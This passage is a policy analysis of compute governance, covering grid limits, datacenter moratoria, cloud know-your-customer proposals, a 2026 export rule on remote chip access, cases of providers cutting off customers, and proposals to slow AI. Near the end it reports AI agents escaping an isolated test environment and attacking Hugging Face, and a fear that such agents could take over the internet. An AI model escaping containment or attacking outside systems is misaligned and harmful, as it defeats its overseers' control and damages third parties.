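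Electricity can delay a datacenter longer than any other part of the project. In November 2026 Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of energy, said in a call with investors that demand for compute had run into limits in the electricity grid and supply chains (Alphabet, 2026). Google has responded partly by signing contracts to cut its electricity use by a gigawatt when the grid is under strain. Utilities build for the few hours of highest demand, so a datacenter that can use less electricity in those hours can often connect before new power lines are finished. Google also bought Intersect, an energy developer, and uses on-site power plants until a grid connection is ready, where local rules allow them.

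Grid operators and regulators therefore also have some leverage. In New York State alone, very large electricity users with a combined demand of more than 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect in May 2026, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). Microsoft added about one gigawatt of capacity worldwide in the second quarter, so the queue equals about three years of Microsoft's growth at that rate. Many projects in such queues never get built, so real demand is probably lower. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

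These limits make it much easier for a cloud company to slow its own growth than to speed it up. Doubling Microsoft's budget would add few chips before 2028 if TSMC's lines, the memory makers and the grid were already at capacity, but halving it could slow Microsoft's growth within months. The effect on the world's supply would depend on what Microsoft held back. If it cancelled chip orders, Nvidia could sell the chips to other companies, but those companies would have to find power elsewhere if Microsoft also left finished, grid-connected buildings empty.

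### New York's moratorium and other local bans

State and local governments can stop a datacenter no matter how much its owner has budgeted. On July 14, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide halt in the United States. For up to a year, the state won't issue discretionary environmental permits for new datacenters that use 50 megawatts or more, unless it has already accepted the application as complete. The halt will end once the state finishes new standards on matters such as energy and water use. A bill passed by the state legislature would cover datacenters above 20 megawatts, but Hochul's office said the bill needed more work.

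New York's moratorium stopped $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). That is less than 1.5% of what the four largest companies plan to spend in 2026, and the projects would have taken several years to build. Associated Press' *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) points out that the largest datacenters weren't going to New York anyway. The datacenter operator Digital Realty expects the order to push investment into other states.

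Other states have been slower to act. Maine's legislature passed a similar freeze in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill. By July, lawmakers had proposed moratoria in at least a dozen states with little progress, though some counties and towns had imposed temporary bans. President Trump has warned states against regulating the AI industry.

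These efforts have a good chance of spreading, given public opinion. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that only one in three Americans approves of the fast pace of datacenter construction, and that most would oppose a datacenter in their own community. After the November elections, investors asked Google how it would manage the risk of local bans. Google has stopped asking state and local governments to sign nondisclosure agreements and now reveals its involvement by the first application or public meeting. It also promises to pay for all the electricity its datacenters use and for the equipment that connects them to the grid.

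A ban in one state mostly moves datacenter construction elsewhere and delays it somewhat. A ban in Northern Virginia or Texas would disrupt construction more, because companies have already secured land, power and fibre connections for many large sites there. If several such states imposed bans together, companies would have to start again on grid connections, which can take five years.

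## Cloud providers as checkers of who uses computing power

The cloud provider that operates a datacenter can measure each customer's use and cut off access. This gives it much more influence over who uses the datacenter than local authorities have, although they can stop a company from building one. Governments already rely on banks to verify customers' identities and look for suspicious payments, and on airlines to keep passenger records and refuse boarding to people who break certain rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four similar roles for compute providers.

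| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect models, data and hardware from theft and attack | Good enough against opportunists, but not against expert state-backed hackers |
| Keeping records | Record who its customers are and how much compute they use | Already routine |
| Verifying | Check customers' identities and whether their use matches what they have declared | Likely for identity, type of work and amount of compute, but not for details of code or data |
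| Enforcing | Refuse, reduce or suspend service | Routine for a whole account, but not for one particular model |

Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before a very large training run, and a customer tells its cloud provider that it is training several small models instead. The provider compares this claim with its records of what the customer's chips have been doing. If the two don't match, the provider can ask for an explanation, report the customer, or withhold further chips until the customer proves it has notified the government. Heim and colleagues would leave most of the records with the provider, which would hand them over only when the law required it.

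A provider could write similar conditions into its terms of service without waiting for a law. But it earns money from every hour of computing it sells, and a customer it turns away may go to a competitor. It therefore has little commercial reason to look closely at its largest customers.

### What a provider can tell without reading customers' data

Billing records show which chips a customer rented, how many and for how long. The provider can use them to estimate how much computing the customer could have done:

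operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × utilisation

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at top speed. If the chips averaged 34% of that speed, a customer would need about 38,000 of them for 90 days to reach the threshold. Heim and colleagues give a figure of 60,000 for the same assumptions, which looks too high. Few customers rent nearly that many chips, so the provider can ignore almost all of its customers. Customers also can't easily falsify the usage records, because the provider creates them.

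The estimate is an upper limit for any single training run, since the customer may have divided the time among many jobs. For a closer figure, a provider can read counters on the chips that record the number of instructions carried out, or measure how much data moves in and out of the chips' memory. Power use is a cruder guide because, although a busy chip draws much more electricity than an idle one, its power use doesn't rise in proportion to the work it does.

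Activity patterns help distinguish training from inference. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular exchanges of data between them and little traffic to the internet. A public chatbot constantly receives questions and sends answers over the internet, and its workload rises and falls with its users' daily routines.

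The difference has become less clear since then. In reinforcement learning, a model generates huge numbers of answers during training and learns from their scores, which means that much of the work is inference. AI agents that spend hours on a research task may also send very little data out of the datacenter, even though they run a finished model.

Automatic classifiers have worked well under easier conditions. Classifiers trained on data from over 3,000 jobs on an MIT system were 95% accurate at telling ten types of AI model apart. Classifiers for other kinds of large-scale computing were similarly accurate, in some cases using only data on power use. But the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and a customer with something to hide could disguise its work, though this would slow it down somewhat.

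Even a 5% error rate could swamp a regulator with false reports. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are training runs that customers should have reported. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would flag nine or ten of these, but also about 50 of the other 990 jobs, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, using the classifier to check the declarations, and having staff investigate the doubtful cases.

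Providers can't tell from any of these measurements what data a customer used or whether it tested its model for dangerous abilities. They don't normally look at customers' code and data, and customers wouldn't accept it if they did. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which could let a customer prove that it had run a particular safety test without revealing the model. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this method for commercial use.

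### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 US cloud providers had no duty to verify who was renting their most advanced chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed such a duty, modelled on banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks. It would apply to customers whose total computing operations exceeded a threshold, which the government would revise as training became more efficient. Providers would keep records, look for fraud and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

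Egan and Heim argued that rented compute is easier to control than sold chips. An exporter can't take chips back from a Chinese buyer, and the buyer can combine several small purchases into a large cluster. Rented chips stay in the provider's building, and the provider knows how much each customer uses. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers, which a bill in Congress proposed that July. They expected American providers to lose market share under a ban while China developed its own computing power or found access elsewhere.

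Early in 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules to carry out part of Biden's executive order. US cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identities of all foreign customers, find out who really owned them, and report any that trained a very large model. The government could also make a provider restrict an account or access from a whole jurisdiction, but only in response to a pattern of malicious hacking.

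Unlike Egan and Heim's plan, the proposal included small foreign customers with no interest in AI and left out American developers, although a dangerous model could just as well come from one of them. A US government advisory committee on telecommunications criticised the broad identity checks as ineffective against hackers, bad for privacy and harmful to American cloud companies. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

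Chinese companies could rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of AI chips as operators there built datacenters to serve China. In January 2026, BIS, the US export-control agency, issued a rule on chip sales to China. According to the Federal Register, the rule requires the Chinese recipient of the chips to screen out unauthorised remote users. This requirement doesn't apply to datacenters in other countries.

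### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with those datacenters in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments. It places restrictions on large-scale rentals to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

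The duties apply to companies that supply advanced chips and servers and to companies that operate them abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that American companies' foreign datacenters are not exempt. The rule does not cover datacenters inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported.

The sale of 2,000 H100s to a datacenter operator in Germany would go like this:

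1. The supplier asks the operator what it has found out about its own customers, including whether companies or people from restricted countries own or control any of them.
2. If the operator can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before going ahead.
3. If the supplier knows or thinks it highly probable that restricted companies will get more computing power than the limit allows, it needs a licence. BIS decides each application case by case.
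4. If it doesn't need a licence, it completes the sale and warns the operator that a later change of use may require one.
5. If the operator later wants to rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese company, it has to get a licence itself.

The last step is the largest change from earlier export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this step applies to whoever has the chips, even a company that played no part in the original sale. An operator therefore has to keep checking its customers for as long as it uses the chips.

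#### The 12 million TPP limit

BIS set the limit at 12 million TPP, its standard measure of computing power. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The limit is therefore equivalent to about 758 H100s. National Law Review calculates that five racks of the newer Blackwell chips, with 72 in each rack, would exceed it.

This is tiny compared with what the leading developers use. OpenAI had more than 2,000 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. At 34% utilisation, 758 H100s would need over 12 years to do 10^26 operations.

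Better algorithms make the low limit easier to justify. If they keep improving at the recent rate for three more years, the same 758 chips could match today's 10^26-operation training run in about three and a half months.

The limit applies to computing capacity, whereas Egan and Heim wanted to count total operations. A customer with 700 H100s for a year would stay below the limit, and one with 1,000 for a week would exceed it, even though the first could do about 36 times as much computing. The advantage of a capacity limit is that an operator can apply it before the work starts, because the contract specifies how many chips the customer will get.

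BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. The link can be purely digital, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across its connected buildings. According to WilmerHale, BIS counts the access that restricted companies receive at these sites. If it counts all those companies together, two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would exceed the limit.

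The rule also covers computing that someone else does for a restricted company. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), this includes training a model and then providing it to such a company. Operators will find this hard to check, because they have records of who rented the chips but not of who later received the model.

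#### Five countries, foundries and exceptions

Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies.

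Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need the five-country licence if the supplier files monthly reports. According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), the reports must include the companies involved and their parents, the destination and end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The reports will give BIS part of the chip registry it lacks, though only for these buyers in the five countries.

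Foundries and packaging companies also have new checks to make, since a Chinese company that can't buy or rent advanced chips might design its own and have them made abroad. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are for datacenters unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The new rule removes some ways of doing so, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's ultimate parent company is based. It also requires a licence for shipments of such chips if BIS has neither approved nor authorised the designer. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers can't qualify as "authorised" and face immediate disruption unless they already have the separate "approved" status.

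BIS exempts commercial recommender systems from its limit on rented compute. Online shops and social media companies use these systems to choose which products or posts to show people. A system qualifies only if it is used exclusively for that purpose and doesn't generate new content. To rely on the exemption, an operator needs to know what the chips are being used for as well as who is renting them. Checking how the chips are used could be harder than spotting a large training run, because a recommender and a small language model can run on the same number of the same chips.

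Shipments already on their way when the rule appeared have 30 days to arrive under the old rules. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Operators that already supplied restricted companies above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, if they want to continue. Otherwise, BIS says, they may "face future export restrictions".

### Whether BIS can regulate a service

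US export controls traditionally apply when goods, software or technology reach someone. BIS previously advised cloud companies that its regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It now bases its authority on how the chips are used. If an operator starts renting them to restricted companies above the limit, BIS treats this as a "transfer" of the chips within the country, even though their location and owner stay the same.

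BIS has a strong legal case when a supplier is about to export chips, since it can already require licences for certain end uses, but a weaker one when a foreign operator already owns the chips and takes on a new customer. WilmerHale questions whether existing law supports every part of the rule, and notes that BIS hasn't identified which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. Even if a court rejected the duties on operators, BIS might keep the checks on new sales. An operator that wanted more chips would then have to answer its supplier's questions anyway.

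BIS also argues that a 2023 rule already required a licence if a restricted company was going to use more than half of a foreign datacenter's compute remotely. It wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable, and the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention rented compute. An operator that followed BIS's published advice on cloud services would have good reason to object.

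US agencies may have disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, wording that WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement. (US agencies now call AI "super intelligence," following an executive order.)

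Congress could settle the question of authority with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the act would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled equipment if its use could seriously threaten US national security or foreign policy. BIS lobbied for the act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power, which makes its present position harder to defend.

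The act is not yet law, and Eastland doesn't name it among the three chip bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. They may find more support by then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push for stricter chip controls after the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive.

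### Where customer checks are weak

A customer that splits its work among unconnected providers may look small to each of them. Banks face the same problem when someone splits a large payment into small ones to avoid being reported. BIS's test for linked datacenters covers sites that work as one system, but not rival providers that keep separate records. Heim and colleagues recommend standard reports that a government could combine, and Egan and Heim want official guidance on how providers can share information without breaking competition law.

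Customers would also find it hard to split up a large training run, because it needs fast connections between chips, whereas inference is easy to split. Customer checks should therefore be better at finding large training runs than at finding large numbers of AI agents.

Shell companies are a harder problem. Customers can give false names and addresses and disguise where they are connecting from. Banks run enhanced checks on high-risk customers, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's ultimate owners. Heim and colleagues think cloud providers could do the same because few customers need enough chips for a frontier model. But BIS's limit of about 758 H100s will cover many more customers, so applying such thorough checks to all of them would be expensive.

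Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) emphasises that the rule applies beyond the direct customer to affiliates with a parent in a restricted country. This should catch subsidiaries whose ownership is on record. It will be less effective against an operator that hides its own customers, because the chip supplier has to rely largely on what the operator tells it. Megaspeed, the Singapore datacenter company that Nvidia stopped supplying, shows the risk of relying on such information.

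Heim and colleagues expect a fairly small loss of privacy if the checks cover only very large customers. Nearly all of those customers are companies, which laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect less than individuals, and providers already collect most of the necessary data for billing and maintenance. Commercial secrecy is a more serious concern. A rival could use records of how many chips a developer used, and for how long, to estimate roughly how large the developer's next model will be. Anthropic's main cloud suppliers are also its competitors, so it would need rules about which of their employees could see its records and what the suppliers could pass to the government.

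Customer checks also work badly when the developer is its own provider, as at Google and Meta. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, so that a company couldn't avoid them by claiming to have no customer. But no company can be relied on to report or suspend itself, so a government would need to compare the company's reports with chip sales, electricity use or inspections. Neither the 2024 proposal nor the November 2026 rule would have required a provider to check what an American developer was training in the United States.

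The new rule leaves a smaller gap for foreign cloud companies than the 2024 proposal, which covered only US providers and their resellers. Coverage now depends on the chips, so the rule applies to a Malaysian or German operator that uses Nvidia hardware. BIS can't inspect every such datacenter, but it can threaten to block future chip deliveries, which is a serious threat while chips are scarce.

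It has much less influence over a Chinese cloud company that uses Huawei's chips. China has little AI computing power of its own, so customers who can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad will struggle to replace them at home. That will get easier as Huawei's production grows, and the rule gives these customers another reason to buy from Huawei. BIS could reduce that incentive by granting licences for less worrying uses, but Chinese developers would keep some of the access the rule was meant to remove.

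## Cutting customers off from computing power and models

A cloud provider or AI developer can refuse a customer in four main ways. It can close the customer's account, reduce the capacity reserved for it, remove a model from a catalogue, or block users of a model because of their country, owner or purpose.

A model catalogue is a cloud service, such as Amazon's Bedrock, that offers models from several developers. The customer's program sends each request to the cloud provider with the name of a model. The provider checks that the account may use that model and passes the request to servers that run it. To remove a model, the provider rejects requests for it, either from all customers or from one group.

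| Refusal | Who can order it | Usual speed | What the customer can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | The cloud or developer, or a government with legal authority | Hours to days | Move to another provider, or sue |
| Reducing reserved capacity | The cloud, within its contract, or a government | Minutes technically, often months under a contract | Rent elsewhere, or drop its least valuable work |
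| Removing a model from a catalogue | The cloud, the model's developer, or a large organisation for its own staff | Minutes to a day | Choose another model, or get the same one elsewhere |
| Blocking by country, owner or purpose | The cloud or developer through its terms, or a government by law | Minutes for a country, weeks or more for an owner or purpose | Hide its location or ownership, or use another model |

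The speeds are rough. Blocking a country is quick because the provider can see where a request seems to come from. Blocking an owner requires investigating companies, and blocking a purpose requires finding out what customers are doing. Contracts matter most for reserved capacity. SpaceX, for example, will soon be able to take back the chips it rents to Anthropic, but only on 90 days' notice.

### Parler and the Israeli military unit

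Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. On January 9, 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend all services to the network just before midnight the next day. Parler, which claimed 15 million accounts, went offline on the night of January 10, according to the *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2021). AWS said Parler had failed to remove posts that incited violence, and Parler acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence.

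Parler sued, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. But the next clause let AWS suspend or end the service "immediately upon notice", and the judge refused to order AWS to restore it. The constitutional right to free speech did not protect Parler, because it applies only against the government. Ten days after the cut-off, Parler had only a bare-bones website that relied on a Russian-owned service, as Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle*.

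Microsoft acted more slowly and cut off much less. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate and said its standard terms prohibited such use (Microsoft, 2025). On September 25, its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions, including ones for cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

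To protect customer privacy, Microsoft didn't look at the stored data. It relied on its own business records, which included the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get. Enforcing a ban on a particular use may therefore depend on leaks, even when the provider owns the machines.

The unit had 50 days between the newspaper report and the cut-off. It seems to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days, and intelligence sources said it planned to use AWS, according to extracts from The Guardian published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon and the Israeli military didn't comment. If the sources were right, Microsoft ended its own involvement, but the surveillance probably continued. Moving stored files is much easier than replacing tens of thousands of AI chips during a shortage.

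### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies were using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 it extended the ban to organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate. The ban includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies (Anthropic, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025).

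Indirect ownership can be hard to count. Suppose a Chinese company owns 80% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a startup. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 48% of the startup, just below the threshold, although it controls both companies. The ban would probably still apply, because Anthropic emphasizes control, but enforcing it would require accurate ownership records for every company in the chain.

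Anthropic's two main reasons for the ban were that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that customers could use Claude's answers to train competing models, a technique called distillation. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that the ban could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

The Chinese-owned companies that Anthropic barred had substitutes. OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China, which had encouraged Alibaba, Baidu and others to develop their own models, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). RTÉ adds that some users in China reach Claude and ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise their location. Anthropic's ban probably makes large-scale use by well-known companies harder, but it can't reliably keep out a determined individual.

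### The Defense Department and Claude

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, cut off its supplier Anthropic. US defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then threatened either to declare the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. This history comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

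On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on the AI service it runs for other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked access immediately. The Defense Department gave itself six months to stop but took more than seven. It told the BBC on October 5 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

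The delay came partly from Maven, the department's main platform for organising intelligence, which the software company Palantir operates. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that Claude was so deeply integrated into Maven that it would have been hard to remove quickly. Under Secretary Emil Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. But the BBC's sources said staff were still using Claude in operations against Iran in late September, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account unless the remaining use was outside Maven.

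The department did find substitutes. It signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and on August 31 it announced that ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on its AI portal, GenAI.mil, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. He isn't a neutral judge, because he had negotiated with Anthropic himself. Another official told DefenseScoop that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official blamed the portal's lack of agents and connections to other software, not its models.

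#### The effect on cloud companies

Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the military, so if the ban had been applied literally, they would have had to stop selling Claude and renting computing power to Anthropic. That would have threatened Anthropic far more than losing the department as a customer.

The formal letter was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon and Google also kept selling Claude to other customers. Claude became unavailable for defence work, which Amazon offered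 to help move to other models on its cloud.

Some customers outside the military left anyway. One Anthropic partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Anthropic feared the full restrictions would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lockheed Martin, which uses models from several vendors, expected little disruption.

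#### Two court rulings

Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures in March and ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude under a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the department's reasonable fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation was enough for the appeals court, which didn't require evidence of bad intent. The ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes.

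Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

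The department argued that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the department has deployed it, or see what staff ask it. Anthropic could refuse to supply the next version, but its ban on certain uses was only a contractual promise. The appeals court was more concerned with limits that a developer builds into a model before delivery. Those limits keep working on a closed network, where the developer can no longer shut off an account.

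### Inference and training

Taking away the chips that train a model does different damage from taking away the chips that run it. Training software regularly saves the model's internal numbers, so a developer that loses its chips can resume later on the same or similar chips. If the software saves every hour, the developer loses at most an hour's work. A month's interruption delays the next model by about a month, but people using the current model notice nothing.

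A halt to inference takes effect with the next request. Chatbots stop answering, and agents stop working because they have to call the model at each step of a task. The developer stops earning money from the affected customers, and its researchers lose their AI assistants if the halt covers internal use.

The provider can also reverse a halt within minutes by accepting requests again, if the model is still on its servers. This makes a short halt a sensible emergency measure when, for example, a group of agents is doing something dangerous. But unless the provider could single out the dangerous accounts, the halt would also stop work that relies on the model at hospitals and small businesses. Interrupted tasks might have to start again, and some customers wouldn't come back.

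A longer cut in capacity might not slow AI research much, because the developer chooses which work to give up. Suppose a developer uses 50 units of computing power for customers, 10 for research agents and 40 for experiments and training. If its cloud provider takes away 20 units, the developer could reduce the computing power for customers by 40% and continue its research as before, at least until the lost revenue forced it to cut research too.

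To slow the research directly, the provider would have to restrict the developer's internal accounts and check that the developer hadn't moved its agents to customer accounts. Removing the model from public catalogues would mostly affect researchers at other organisations who rely on it, and wouldn't affect the developer's own agents.

### Ways around a refusal

If one cloud removed Claude from its catalogue, customers could get it from another cloud or directly from Anthropic, if the new seller had enough chips to serve them. But moving costs money. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator notes that cloud companies let customers bring data in for free but can charge thousands of dollars to move it out. Customers who have built their software around one cloud's special tools also have to adapt it.

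Take-or-pay contracts give large AI developers better protection than Parler had. Google and Meta are even harder to cut off because they run models in their own datacenters. To cut them off, a government would have to give orders to the companies themselves or to their electricity suppliers.

Nobody can recall a downloadable model once people have copies. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Four of Nvidia's Rubin chips have a total of 1,152 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model and leave a little for running it. A company that has lost access to Claude could run such a model on one server of its own, though perhaps with worse results. Serving millions of people would take far more chips, so cloud providers could still limit how widely anyone offered the model.

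### Private power and public rules

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, and said that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the fate of the armed forces. The same objection applies to civilian services. AWS gave Parler, a network with millions of users, less than two days' notice before cutting it off. AWS acted on its own interpretation of its terms, and no court considered the case until Parler was offline.

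In the Israeli case, Smith answered that Microsoft isn't a government and, like every company, decides what to sell. That argument is good when customers have many alternatives, but it is weaker when the seller is one of three dominant cloud companies, and weaker still during a chip shortage.

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposes regulating clouds like electricity and water utilities. Neutrality rules would limit how much a cloud could favour some customers over others, and structural separation would keep it from owning businesses that compete with its customers. Rules on moving data would make it easier for customers to leave. The plan also includes identity checks on customers, so clouds wouldn't have to serve everyone without question. But a strict neutrality rule could prevent refusals like Microsoft's, so the law would have to list acceptable reasons for cutting a customer off.

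Public officials can misuse this power too. Lin found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process before penalising it, but the appeals court, ruling under the other law, rejected Anthropic's constitutional objections. If the appeals ruling stands, the department can exclude an American supplier from its contracts without showing that the supplier meant any harm. That authority covers only defence work, so a law letting officials order cloud providers to drop private customers would go much further. Those customers would need a hearing before the cut-off or, in an emergency, within days of it.

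## Slowing AI on purpose: companies, governments and treaties

A deliberate slowdown of frontier AI would have to cover all the leading developers, because when a cloud provider drops one developer, the others carry on. The companies could try to arrange a slowdown themselves, a single government could impose it by law, or several governments could agree on it by treaty.

### Amodei's proposal

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive made the best-known case for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment, and hundreds of them had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing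 AI models. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
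3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei doesn't want to halt training, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists three things he suggests companies could limit together in the second step: the amount of compute used for training, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Training compute is probably the easiest to check, because cloud providers already meter it. But a cap on training alone would still let companies run research agents.

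Amodei went further in a second essay on November 30. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he proposed a law that might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. If a developer normally produced a new generation every six months, the wait would stretch that to eight or nine months and cut the pace by a quarter to a third. The effect would be smaller if the developer's staff and older models kept working on the successor during the wait.

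He also revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic's chips may not have sat idle during the delay, because a developer can switch them to other models, as OpenAI did when it restricted its Astra model in August.

### How others replied

Most of Amodei's competitors supported him. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. OpenAI had already paused Astra's training for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction and pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body.

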